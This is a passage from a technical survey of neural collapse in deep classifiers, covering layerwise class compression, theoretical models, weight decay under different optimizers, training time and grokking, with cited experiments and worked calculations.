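The experiment is less informative about why networks stop short of collapse at the end of training, because these networks never reached zero training error. Training one layer at a time was also difficult and required careful tuning. With more than three epochs per layer, the first one or two layers compressed the classes further, but the deeper layers got stuck at higher values of the loss and of both metrics. Poor optimization can therefore also limit collapse, and the model does not account for this because it describes only the best solution.

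### Spread across the layers of ordinary networks

Networks trained in the usual way also compress their classes gradually. *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues, 2023) measured the within-class share of the total variance, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_T), at every layer of plain, convolutional and residual networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

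The share fell with depth and stayed small from some layer onward. Rangamani and colleagues call a layer collapsed when the share is below about 0.2. This criterion is loose, since a share of 0.2 corresponds to a trace ratio of 0.25, 25 times Rupa's cut-off of 0.01.

In plain ten-layer networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, they then replaced the upper layers with fixed simplex frames and trained the rest. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did not reduce accuracy, but fixing earlier layers as well did, so the lower half of these networks evidently did the computation that depended on the data. Features within a class also varied in more dimensions in the early layers than in the later ones, so the networks seem to have spread the images out before compressing each class.

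A more precise pattern comes from He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*. Their measure, separation fuzziness, is Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†), which is C times the NC1 metric when the classes are balanced. After l layers it is approximately

D_l ≈ ρˡ D₀,

where D₀ is the value for the raw images and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Each layer therefore removes about the same fraction of the remaining fuzziness.

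He and Su trained nine plain networks on Fashion-MNIST, with depths of 4, 8 and 20 and three optimizers. The correlation between log D_l and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.000 for all nine. In the 20-layer network trained with Adam, each layer multiplied the fuzziness by about ρ = 0.818, which halved it every 3.45 layers. At that rate, the 19 layers before the last reduce it to about 2% of its value for the raw images. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10, with imbalanced classes and in convolutional networks, though it was slightly clearer in plain networks.

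In a 20-layer network trained for 600 epochs, this pattern began to emerge only around epoch 100. Before training, the fuzziness can even rise from layer to layer. Early in training, the lower layers improve fastest.

If ρ stayed constant, adding layers could bring a network as close to collapse as desired, but ρ can rise with the network's depth. The 20-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST ended with more fuzziness than the 8-layer ones, probably because they were harder to optimize. Final fuzziness was lowest at 6 layers on MNIST, 10 on Fashion-MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10, so more complex images benefited from more layers.

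In the model of Tirer and colleagues, spread also falls by a constant factor per layer if every layer has the same β and the features are already near collapse. This does not explain He and Su's law, which holds from the raw images onward, before the features are near collapse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* that spread falls by at least a constant factor per layer in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers.

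The proof assumes that the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another and have more dimensions than there are examples. It also assumes that the trained weights are the smallest that fit the labels, that all layers scale their inputs by nearly equal amounts, and that each weight matrix stretches a few directions strongly and all others by at most a small factor ε. Each layer then multiplies the spread within classes, relative to the distances between them, by a factor of order ε²/n^(1/L), where L is the number of layers.

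With such inputs, a single linear layer could collapse every class exactly. The decline in this theorem is gradual because the small weights spread the collapse across the layers. Ordinary networks may also compress gradually for this reason, which β does not account for.

Linear networks are a reasonable stand-in for the upper layers of real ones. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 in which only the first three layers were nonlinear. Those three layers made the classes almost linearly separable, and the five linear layers then compressed each class's features much as the upper layers of a fully nonlinear network did.

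### When a small network cannot merge its inputs

The matrix H₀ can hold any features, so the model of Tirer and colleagues does not show how the original inputs affect the final spread. This effect can be calculated directly in a network with one hidden layer.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with 1 and 2 in one class and −1 and −2 in the other. A hidden unit with weight w and no added constant outputs max(0, wx). For positive x this is proportional to x, so the feature of 2 is exactly twice as long as the feature of 1 whatever the weights are, and training cannot bring the two together. If the two class means have equal length, the trace ratio stays at 0.25/1.125, or about 0.22.

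Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, found the same pattern in a broader setting. They study networks with one hidden layer of such units (ReLUs) on orthogonally separable data, where two inputs have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they belong to different classes. Training uses gradient flow from very small initial weights, without weight decay.

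The weights grow forever, so the theorem describes the features after dividing out this growth. Under some further conditions on the data and the initial weights, the feature of an input x from class k tends to

s_k ⟨u_k, x⟩ φ_k.

Here φ_k is a vector of length 1 that all examples of the class share, and s_k is a positive constant. The vector u_k is the direction in input space that maximizes the smallest projection of any example in the class. The features of a class therefore point in the same direction but differ in length, depending on how far each input extends along u_k. Features of different classes are orthogonal.

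For two classes, the proof divides training into two phases. While the weights are still tiny, each hidden unit that responds to the data turns toward the inputs of one class, which makes the features of the two classes orthogonal. Later, gradient flow tends toward the largest possible margin, which aligns the features within each class.

Scaling every feature to length 1 would remove the remaining spread and produce exact collapse. In the numerical example, the features of 1 and 2 would become identical. Min and colleagues suggest that this effect may help explain how normalization layers contribute to neural collapse.

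The assumption about the data is strong. Pixel values are normally nonnegative, so raw images cannot have negative inner products and can satisfy the condition only if their pixel values are shifted. Min and colleagues report that simple real data approximately satisfy the condition and show the predicted pattern.

*Beyond Unconstrained Features* drops this assumption but penalizes the last layer and the features, as the free-feature model does. As explained earlier, exact collapse in such a network requires, for each class, a linear function of the input that has the same positive value on all training examples of that class. The function must also be zero or negative on all other examples. Whether suitable functions exist depends partly on the number of input dimensions d:

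- If flat boundaries cannot separate each class from the rest, exact collapse is impossible, however wide the hidden layer is.
- If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires d to be at least the total number of examples Cn, a suitable function exists for every class and the optimum is exactly collapsed.
- If d is smaller than the number of examples per class n, exact collapse is usually impossible, as in the earlier MNIST example.

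CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers per image and 5,000 training images per class, so it meets the last of these conditions. CIFAR-100 has the same image size but only 500 training images per class and 50,000 in total, so the number of dimensions alone does not determine which condition applies.

In this middle range, noise affects whether the optimum is collapsed. The paper considers two classes with opposite centers μ and −μ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. It proves that the optimum is very likely to be collapsed if σ/‖μ‖ is below roughly √((d − n)/(d log n)), up to a constant factor. With d = 784, the formula gives 0.24 for n = 500 examples per class and 0.13 for n = 700, so the extra 200 examples per class roughly halve the noise that the guarantee allows.

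With one more hidden layer, a three-layer network has an exactly collapsed optimum as long as its first layer is wide enough. A wide first layer can turn the inputs into linearly independent vectors, which the second layer can then collapse. The limits on shallow networks therefore do not explain why deep, wide networks keep some spread. The theorems also apply only to the optimal weights, which training may not find.

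### A law for depth and width

In *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) calculated how much spread remains after training for a given depth, width and dataset. Their network has L linear hidden layers of N units each, and its weights before training are random with fixed variances. They found the most probable inner products between the examples' features once the network has to fit the labels.

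To make the equations solvable, Gawade and colleagues assume that the inputs are perfectly symmetric. Swapping two examples of a class, or two whole classes, must leave the table of inner products between inputs unchanged. The trace ratio then falls by the same factor at every layer. For large N, the ratio at the last hidden layer divided by the ratio of the raw inputs tends to

exp(−W₀(μτe^{Cτ})), with τ = L/N.

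W₀ is the Lambert function, and W₀(z) is the positive number x for which x·eˣ = z. μ is a ratio of two between-class variances, the variance of the labels and the variance that untrained weights would produce at the last hidden layer. As long as μ stays the same, depth and width affect the result only through τ.

For a worked value, take five classes of ten examples whose centers form a regular simplex. Let the centers have an average squared coordinate of 1, and let the noise have standard deviation 1.5. With one of the paper's choices of weight variances, μ is 1.36. A network with 16 layers of 64 units has τ = 0.25, so

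μτe^{Cτ} = 1.36 × 0.25 × 3.49 ≈ 1.18.

Since 0.63 × e^0.63 ≈ 1.18, the fraction of the trace ratio that remains is exp(−0.63), or about 0.53. The ratio is 1.72 for the inputs, so it falls to about 0.91, which is far from collapse. With 256 units per layer instead of 64, about 90% of the original ratio would remain.

A wider network of this kind collapses less because the labels move each layer's features only slightly from those that random weights produce. The depth-width law describes this movement. In *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, a wide first layer makes collapse possible, but that result concerns the best possible weights.

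Moving the class centers farther apart lowers the trace ratio of the inputs but also lowers μ, so each layer compresses less. Reducing the noise while keeping the centers fixed also lowers this ratio, but it makes each layer compress more.

Gawade and colleagues compared the theory with linear networks of 16 layers and 256 units, trained on 40 examples from four Gaussian classes. The trace ratio fell more slowly than predicted in the first layers, then fell by about the predicted factor per layer. They also applied the underlying theory, without the closed formula, to a nonlinear network with three hidden layers. The trained networks collapsed more strongly in the deeper layers than the theory predicted.

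The formula may also be unreliable for deep networks with many examples. Its derivation assumes that the width is much larger than the depth, and Gawade and colleagues say that researchers have so far checked it against trained networks only when LP/N is much smaller than 1, where P is the number of training examples. In the worked example, LP/N is 12.5. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, even a single hidden layer would need far more than 50,000 units to meet this condition.

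## Weight decay: 3,900 training runs with six optimizers

In the idealized models, a penalty on the features makes it optimal for each class's features to collapse to a single point, and weight decay is the closest thing to that penalty in ordinary training. But decay also keeps a network's weights small, which limits how sharply its features can change with the input, and very strong decay stops a network from fitting its training data at all. This is why some accounts say decay causes neural collapse and others say it prevents it. The experiments mostly support the first view, since more decay usually brings tighter classes as long as the network can still fit its training set.

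Zhao and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with about 3,900 training runs. They found that neural collapse depends on how the optimizer applies weight decay as well as on how strong the decay is.

### Coupled and decoupled decay

At each step, SGD with momentum multiplies its running sum of past gradients, V, by a momentum coefficient ν, often 0.9, and adds the new gradient. Coupled decay treats the pull toward zero as part of the gradient:

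V ← νV + ∇L + λW, then W ← W − ηV.

Decoupled decay leaves the running sum alone and shrinks the weights directly:

V ← νV + ∇L, then W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηV.

With coupled decay, each pull toward zero stays in the running sum and acts again in later steps. For the same λ, its total effect is therefore 1/(1 − ν) times as large as with decoupled decay, or ten times as large for ν = 0.9.

Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. With coupled decay, it divides the pull toward zero by the same number, so a weight with large gradients gets a weaker pull than an equally large weight with small gradients. AdamW is Adam with decoupled decay, which shrinks every weight by the same fraction ηλ per step. Many modern optimizers use the decoupled version by default.

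That fraction can be tiny. Decoupled decay on its own would shrink the weights by only 1.7% over 200 epochs on Fashion-MNIST with batches of 128 images, an initial step size of 0.001, two tenfold cuts in step size and λ = 5×10⁻⁴.

### Six optimizers on three datasets

Zhao and colleagues trained a 9-layer ResNet and a 9-layer VGG on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used SGD, Adam and Signum, each with coupled and with decoupled decay. Signum uses only the sign of each entry in the running sum, so all weights move by the same amount.

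The 3,888 training runs cover 2×3×6 = 36 combinations of network, dataset and optimizer. Each combination has 108 runs, one for every choice of step size (three values), momentum coefficient (six) and decay strength (six). The largest decay strength was 0.5, except for AdamW and decoupled Signum, where it was 10. Each run lasted 200 epochs. The analysis uses only the roughly 2,500 runs that reached at least 99% training accuracy.

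The following results are for the ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, with settings modelled on the 2020 experiment. All three metrics would be zero at exact collapse.

| Optimizer | Decay | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | coupled | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGD | decoupled | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | coupled | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
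| Signum | decoupled | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

Coupled decay gave the lower value on every metric with each optimizer. Stronger decay also generally lowered the metrics across all runs.

Momentum strengthened the effect of weight decay under SGD. Two runs with λ = 0.005 and momentum coefficients of 0.7 and 0.9 ended with nearly the same training loss, but the second was closer to collapse. Momentum multiplies the effect of each decay step by 3.3 in the first run and by 10 in the second, so the second run applied about three times as much decay in total. It also took larger steps along the gradient, so decay may not be the only reason for the difference.

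### A sum that only decay can shrink

Zhao and colleagues introduce another measure, NC0, to explain the difference between optimizers. It is based on the sum of the classifier's weight vectors, s = w_1 + … + w_C. Under NC3, the weight vectors are proportional to the centered class means. Those means add up to zero, so s must become negligible compared with W.

Under SGD, cross-entropy cannot change this sum, so only weight decay can shrink s. For an example with feature h, the gradient with respect to w_c is (p_c − y_c)h, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The p_c and the y_c each add up to 1 across classes, so the gradients of all the classes add up to zero.

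With decoupled decay, each step multiplies s by exactly 1 − ηλ. Take η = 0.1, λ = 5×10⁻⁴ and 39,100 steps, which is 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. The fraction of s that remains is

(1 − 0.00005)^39,100 ≈ 0.14.

Coupled decay with a momentum coefficient of 0.9 acts about ten times as strongly and leaves only about three billionths.

Adam behaves differently because it rescales the gradients, so they no longer add up to zero. Zhao and colleagues analyze an extreme case, SignGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. They fix the features at a perfect simplex frame, with one example per class, and train only W, starting from zero. W is then a square matrix, and the gradient pushes its diagonal entries up and all the others down.

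The true push on a diagonal entry is C−1 times as strong as the push on any other entry, which keeps the sum of each column at zero. SignGD makes all the pushes equally strong, so without decay each column sum would fall by (C−2)η per step. Decoupled decay balances the pushes only when the diagonal entries reach 1/λ and the others −1/λ. Each column then adds up to −(C−2)/λ, which is −16,000 for ten classes and λ = 5×10⁻⁴. NC0, defined here as ‖s‖²/C, tends to (C−2)²/λ². (The theorem in the main text leaves out the division by C, but the appendix includes it.)

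With coupled decay, the weights can settle only where λW cancels the gradient itself. The columns of the gradient add up to zero, so those of W must do so too. Zhao and colleagues prove that NC0 first rises and then returns to zero if the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule. (The paper's overview table has the two SignGD results the wrong way round.)

However, the weight sum does not affect the network's predictions, because adding the same vector v to every w_c raises all of an example's scores by ⟨v, h⟩ and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the SignGD example with decoupled decay and ten classes, the part shared by all the w_c makes up 64% of the squared size of W. Subtracting it leaves a perfect simplex frame that lines up with the class means. The theorem also holds the features fixed in a collapsed state, so the result shows how NC3 can fail but does not show whether the features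 of a class gather at a point.

The experiments fit this reading. Among 399 runs of the ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, NC0 accounted for 73% of the variation in NC3. It was much less closely related to NC1 and NC2.

### Tight classes under AdamW

For each optimizer, Zhao and colleagues also picked out the run with the lowest NC3 value among those with more than 99% training accuracy:

| Optimizer | Decay strength λ | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
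|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, coupled | 0.05 | 0.000015 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SGD, decoupled | 0.05 | 0.00015 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Adam | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 5 | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

With stronger decay, decoupled SGD came at least as close to collapse as coupled SGD on the three standard metrics. Its poor results in the first table were probably due to the weaker total decay.

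AdamW reached an NC1 value of 0.01, as low as any other optimizer in the table, and the lowest NC2 value. But NC3 stayed at 0.49, and NC0 rose far above its starting value. Zhao and colleagues call this partial neural collapse. They conclude that AdamW does not lead to collapse, which is correct if collapse requires all the properties together. AdamW can still pull the features of each class very close to a point if the decay is strong enough, as it did here with λ at 10,000 times the usual 5×10⁻⁴.

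In another experiment, they trained the ResNet on MNIST with a mixture of AdamW's decoupled weight decay and Adam's coupled weight decay, keeping the total at 5×10⁻⁴. As they increased the coupled share, the collapse metrics improved smoothly, particularly NC0, NC2 and NC3. Validation accuracy hardly changed, so networks can differ considerably in how far they collapse and still classify new images about equally well.

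This experiment does not fully separate the effect of the kind of decay from the effect of its strength. At the step sizes in the main experiment, 0.001 to 0.01, a decoupled decay of 5×10⁻⁴ would shrink the weights by 1.7% to 16% over 200 epochs. The runs at the AdamW end of the range therefore had little effective decay. The same problem affects a comparison of Adam and AdamW on ImageNet, in which a 50-layer ResNet collapsed less fully with AdamW. That experiment used a step size of 0.0003 and decay strengths of at most 0.001.

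### Decay in the feature layers and in the last layer

Weight decay normally applies to the whole network, but its effect on collapse could differ between the layers that compute the features and the last linear layer. The perturbation model of Tirer and colleagues predicts that the penalty on the features matters more for collapse than the penalty on the last layer's weights. To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and MNIST using SGD with momentum. The baseline used a decay of 5×10⁻⁴ throughout the network. In the other runs, they either doubled or removed the decay in only one part of the network. All the networks reached zero training error at around epoch 40.

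These are the NC1 values at epoch 100, averaged over three random starting points:

| Change to the decay | CIFAR-10, squared error | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | MNIST, squared error | MNIST, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0061 | 0.062 | 0.0008 | 0.004 |
| Doubled in the last layer | 0.0055 | 0.040 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Doubled in the feature layers | 0.0022 | 0.024 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
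| Removed from the last layer | 0.0048 | 0.104 | 0.0017 | 0.009 |
| Removed from the feature layers | 0.028 | 0.174 | 0.041 | 0.031 |

These runs are the most direct evidence on the direction of the effect, because each changed only the decay. Doubling the decay in the feature layers at least halved NC1 in all four settings. Removing it from those layers multiplied NC1 by about 3 to 8 in three settings and by about 50 in the fourth, MNIST with squared error. Changing the last layer's decay had smaller effects, and in one setting, CIFAR-10 with squared error, removing it slightly lowered NC1.

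The feature layers contain nearly all of the network's roughly 11 million weights, though, and the last layer has only 5,120, so doubling the decay in the feature layers affects far more weights. The experiment shows that decay in the feature layers matters more in practice, but not that it matters more per weight.

Weight decay in the last layer seems to keep difficult classes from increasing the spread of the others. Tirer and colleagues blurred every MNIST image of a 4 or 9, making the two digits harder to tell apart. With the usual last-layer decay, the features of the other eight digits stayed about as tightly clustered as before. With a tenth of that decay or none, they spread out too.

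### Why balanced layers leave no room for spread

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, study weight decay itself instead of a penalty on the features, in networks trained with squared error that end in at least two linear layers. They prove that the features before the last layer have little spread within classes if three conditions hold:

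- The network's scores are close to the target vectors.
- Neighboring linear layers are nearly balanced. If W is the last layer's matrix and U the one before it, this means that WᵀW ≈ UUᵀ.
- The weights and features are not too large.

A short calculation shows why, for perfect fit and perfect balance. Take two examples of the same class with features h = Ug and h′ = Ug′, where g and g′ are the outputs of the layer before U. Both examples have the same scores, so their difference d = h − h′ satisfies Wd = 0. Balance then gives

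‖Uᵀd‖² = dᵀUUᵀd = dᵀWᵀWd = ‖Wd‖² = 0.

But d = U(g − g′), so ‖d‖² = (Uᵀd)ᵀ(g − g′) = 0, and the two features are identical. Two features with equal scores can differ only in directions that the last layer maps to zero, and the output of a balanced layer U has no component in those directions.

If the scores differ from their targets by a total distance ε₁ and the balance is off by ε₂, the trace ratio is at most of order (ε₁ + √ε₂)². Small errors therefore allow little spread, but the bound rules out spread completely only if both errors are zero.

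Weight decay produces the balance. In gradient flow on linear layers, the loss changes WᵀW and UUᵀ by the same amount, so without decay their difference stays constant. With decay, the difference shrinks as exp(−2λt). For plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 and λ = 5×10⁻⁴, it halves about every 6,900 steps. This explains how decay can remove spread that has no effect on the loss.

Jacot and colleagues also prove that gradient descent with decay can meet all three conditions. In the first phase of training, the loss falls quickly to a level set by the decay. In a second, longer phase, the linear layers become balanced. However, the proof requires the first layer to have at least as many units as training examples (50,000 for CIFAR-10). It also requires that no later layer be wider than the one before it, that the activation function be smooth, and that the initial weights satisfy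 a special condition.

In the theorem, stronger weight decay balances the layers sooner but leaves a larger training error. The theorem therefore takes the decay strength λ to be of order ε₁². The number of steps it requires grows as λ shrinks, so very tight classes need weak decay and very long training.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Jacot and colleagues added extra layers, the last few of them linear, to standard networks. The linear layers became steadily more balanced during training, while the nonlinear layers stayed much less balanced. The number of linear layers had little effect on NC1. These results support the proposed mechanism for linear layers, but most networks have only one linear layer at the end, and the theorem does not cover them.

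### Decay keeps the loss curved

The shape of cross-entropy is a second reason why weight decay should help. By the averaging argument, replacing all the features of a class with their mean can only lower the loss. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the loss curves, and cross-entropy becomes almost flat when the scores are large. A network with large weights and features can therefore have a nearly optimal loss even if its classes are widely spread.

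Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, derive a bound from this for networks with batch normalization before the last layer. Batch normalization rescales each feature coordinate to a variance set by a trainable number. Weight decay on these numbers limits the length of the features, and weight decay on W limits the scores.

They measure collapse by the average cosine between centered features of the same class, which is 1 if all of them point in the same direction. If the penalized loss is within ε of its minimum, then for all but a fraction δ of the classes this cosine is at least

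1 − ((C−1)/C) · √(128ρε(1−δ)/δ), with ρ = (Ce/λ)^(κC).

Here e is Euler's number and κ is a small constant. Increasing λ lowers ρ, so the guarantee becomes stronger for the same ε.

The bound is very loose. Pan and Cao give no value for κ, but if it is 0.1, with ten classes and λ = 5×10⁻⁴, the loss would have to be within about 2×10⁻¹⁰ of its minimum to guarantee a cosine of 0.9 for 90% of the classes. The cosine also does not measure differences in length, so features with a cosine of 1 can still be at different points.

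Pan and Cao's experiments are more informative. They trained VGG networks on 8,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with weight decay from 3×10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². With batch normalization, features of the same class became better aligned as the decay increased. Without batch normalization, collapse was unstable or even fell with more decay. In VGG networks trained on a version of ImageNet with small images, more decay again aligned features within each class, but it also made the features of different classes more similar, contrary to the theory.

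A separate experiment tested the role of feature length on artificial data with four classes. The scale of the batch normalization layer was fixed at various values instead of being trained. Smaller scales produced more collapse, except in a six-layer network on the easier of two tasks, where collapse was nearly perfect at every scale.

### When decay is too strong

A network that cannot fit its training set never enters the terminal phase. Too much weight decay prevents real networks from fitting, as it does the free-feature model. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Adam failed to train the ResNet on Fashion-MNIST when the decay was above 0.05.

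In preliminary experiments, small vision transformers were more sensitive to weight decay. On CIFAR-10, both training and validation accuracy fell quickly once the decay became too strong. With Adam and AdamW, NC3 improved and then worsened as the decay increased. These runs are hard to compare with the others because Zhao and colleagues kept every transformer that reached 50% training accuracy, and some of those may have been far from fitting their training data.

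There is good evidence that too much weight decay prevents a network from fitting its training data. There is much less evidence about how the spread within classes changes in such networks, because the main analysis excludes runs that failed to fit. The finding that more decay brings more collapse therefore applies only to networks that still learned their training sets.

The other argument against decay is that, by the Lipschitz bound, strong enough decay would keep the feature map too flat to collapse a training set containing nearly identical inputs from different classes. This is mathematically correct.

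None of these experiments tests whether this happens at ordinary decay strengths, and there are reasons to doubt it. Such pairs are rare in the standard image datasets, and in the VGG experiment by Munn and colleagues, stronger weight penalties lowered the spread along with the slope. Batch normalization also weakens the link between decay and steepness because it cancels the overall scale of the weights just before it, so halving all of those weights leaves the normalized output practically unchanged.

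### Whether collapse needs decay at all

Rangamani and Banburski-Fahey (2022) make the strongest claim for weight decay in *Neural Collapse in Deep Homogeneous Classifiers and The Role of Weight Decay*, concluding that it is necessary for collapse. They study homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the scores by a power of that constant. They derive collapse at certain minima of squared error with weight decay, where the network nearly fits the labels.

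According to Tirer and colleagues, the claim that weight decay is necessary comes from a strict definition of collapse. Rangamani and Banburski-Fahey require the features themselves to form a simplex frame, without first subtracting the global mean. If the last layer has no constants b and its weights line up with such features, then when the correct class scores a, every other class scores −a/(C−1). These scores cannot match targets of 1 and 0. With ten classes, the best choice is a = 0.9, which leaves a squared error of 0.1 per example. Exact collapse in this sense therefore cannot minimize a loss that consists only of squared error.

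Under the usual definition, orthogonal features also count as collapsed, and they can produce scores of exactly 1 and 0. Collapsed features can therefore reach zero squared error, so the argument for necessity fails.

Jacot and colleagues also object to Rangamani and Banburski-Fahey's assumption that the scores of all training examples miss their targets in the same symmetric way. Rangamani and Banburski-Fahey do not prove this, and it does not hold exactly in practice. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* (Xu, Rangamani and colleagues, 2022), a longer analysis from the same group, combines weight decay with a normalization of the weights. Jacot and colleagues object that its argument needs a different penalty from the one people use, and solutions of a particular size that may not exist.

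For cross-entropy, the analysis of gradient flow on free features shows that collapse is possible without decay. Zhao and colleagues argue that their result on the weight sum s is evidence against this, because SGD never reduces s without decay. But a constant s does not rule out collapse. NC3 compares W with the class means only after scaling both to the same size, and without decay W keeps growing under cross-entropy, so s becomes negligible beside it.

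The experiments by Zhao and colleagues make a better case that weight decay is needed in practice. They trained the ResNet on Fashion-MNIST by SGD without decay, and it classified every training image correctly after 40 epochs. Its lowest NC1 value in 2,000 epochs was about 0.2, whereas the best run with decay reached about 0.02 in 200 epochs. Zhao and colleagues accept that the network without decay might eventually collapse with longer training.

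## Early stopping: how long collapse takes

A network whose features are still spread out within each class may not have trained for long enough. Neural collapse is a limit, and most training ends well before a network gets close to it. With early stopping, people check accuracy on held-out data during training and keep the version of the network that scored best. This rule does not take into account the spread within classes, which may still be falling when that version is saved.

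Early stopping does not always end training before the terminal phase. In the 2020 experiment, most networks were more accurate on test images at the last epoch than when they first reached zero training error, so many of them would probably have kept training under early stopping. But two of the three ImageNet networks lost accuracy over the same period, and early stopping could have ended their training before their classes tightened further.

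### Error, loss and spread fall at different speeds

Training error usually reaches zero well before the loss levels off, and the spread within classes can take longer still.

One of Rupa's experiments shows how far apart these times can be. A plain network with five hidden layers classified all its MNIST training images correctly from epoch 10, when its trace ratio was about 0.3. With cross-entropy loss, the ratio had fallen only to about 0.1 by epoch 200. Rupa then switched to squared error, and the ratio dropped below 0.01 at epoch 310.

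Another run used cross-entropy for all 600 epochs, and its ratio never fell below 0.076. That run also lowered its step size gradually, so it does not show what 600 epochs at a larger step size would have done.

Sakamoto and Sato give a theoretical reason for the delay. They build on the proof by Jacot and colleagues for networks that end in linear layers. For step size η and decay strength λ, these numbers of steps are enough, up to constant factors:

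- (1/η)·log(1/ε₁) steps to bring the training loss down to ε₁.
- (1/(λη))·log(1/ε₂) steps to bring the spread down to the order of ε₁ + ε₂.

Only the time for the spread depends on λ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 5×10⁻⁴, 1/η is 10 and 1/(λη) is 20,000. Halving λ would double 1/(λη) to 40,000.

The delay arises because weight decay has to balance the last two layers before the remaining spread disappears, and the proof guarantees only that each step shrinks the imbalance by a factor of 1 − ηλ. Both times are upper bounds, so the theorem allows a long delay between fitting and collapse but does not prove that one must occur.

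### Grokking

Sakamoto and Sato use this delay to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training set early, does poorly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply. They argue that the features of new inputs stay widely spread after the network has fitted the training set, and that test accuracy rises when this spread shrinks.

They support the link between spread and accuracy with a bound on the test error. Let V be the variance of a class's features over the population, after dividing all features by the length of the longest one. Let m be the distance from the class's mean feature to the boundary with another class, measured on the same scale. If the mean is on the correct side, the probability that a new input of the class falls on the wrong side of that boundary is at most

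1/(1 + m²/V).

With m = 0.5, this is 17% for V = 0.05 and 1% for V = 0.0025. For ten classes, the bound sums nine such terms, which gives a useless 150% in the first case and 9% in the second. Real error rates are usually much lower, because the bound uses only the variance and has to hold for every distribution.

Their bound on the gap between V and the training-set variance is too loose to apply to their own experiments. With ten classes, 100 images per class and a 5% chance of failure, one term in the proof is already 2.3, although V can never exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 53,000 images per class. The evidence that the two variances fall together in these networks is therefore experimental.

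In the main experiment, Sakamoto and Sato trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on only 1,000 MNIST images. They made its initial weights eight times as large as usual, a change that had produced grokking in earlier work. They trained it for 300,000 steps, or 30,000 passes through the data, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01.

When the network first fitted the training images, the features of new images were still widely spread, and many lay on the wrong side of a boundary. By step 100,000, the training features had collapsed almost to points, the features of new images were less spread out, and test accuracy had reached 88%. For these settings 1/(λη) is also 100,000, though the theorem covers plain gradient descent, not AdamW.

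They then varied the weight decay, with five random starting points for each value. In every setting, the spread fell at about the time test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted its training set. Stronger decay made both changes happen earlier. The same happened on Fashion-MNIST, where tripling the training set to 3,000 images made test accuracy rise slightly earlier.

These results fit the explanation, but they do not show that the falling spread caused the improvement. Decay also shrinks the oversized initial weights, which could have tightened the classes and raised accuracy without one causing the other.

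Such a long delay also seems to need unusual conditions. A small convolutional network did not grok on MNIST, probably because its features were already concentrated when it first fitted the training images. A one-layer transformer did not grok on MNIST or on three text datasets. Spread still often kept falling after these networks had fitted their training data. As spread fell, the convolutional network's test accuracy rose further with a decay of 0.1, and the transformer's accuracy rose slightly on two of the text datasets. Stopping such networks early would leave them less collapsed but reduce accuracy only a little.

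The same variance limits how much information the features can hold about the input beyond its label. Sakamoto and Sato add noise of standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the rescaled features, since without noise this information can be infinite. With the noise, it is at most V/(2σ²) nats, averaged over classes. For V = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, that is 0.5 nats, or about 0.7 bits. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on all of CIFAR-10 from ordinary initial weights, estimates of this information fell along with the spread, including after the network had fitted its training set.

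### Whether good accuracy on new data needs collapse

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* that generalization does not require neural collapse. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed prime. They measured collapse by dividing the spread of each pair of classes by the squared distance between their means.

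This ratio began to fall while the network was still memorizing its training examples. Flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly, improved sharply only when accuracy on new examples began to rise.

Sakamoto and Sato reply that the ratio combines two effects. Doubling the distance between class means divides the ratio by four even if no class gets tighter, and the means move apart while a network is fitting its labels. Their own measure divides the spread by the length of the longest feature instead, so it is less sensitive to the means moving apart. The objection is reasonable, but they did not test it on modular arithmetic, which they consider closer to regression than to classification.

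Their reply also does not address the most direct experiment in the other paper. Han, Adilova and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an added term that rewarded a high ratio. The ratio rose for most of training and the class means moved away from a simplex frame, yet validation accuracy matched that of ordinary training. The result shows that a network can perform equally well without neural collapse, but it does not show exactly how wide the classes became, because the added term could raise the ratio partly by pushing class means together.

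The two papers are compatible on this point because Sakamoto and Sato's error bound implies that tight, well-separated classes are enough for good accuracy, but not that they are necessary.

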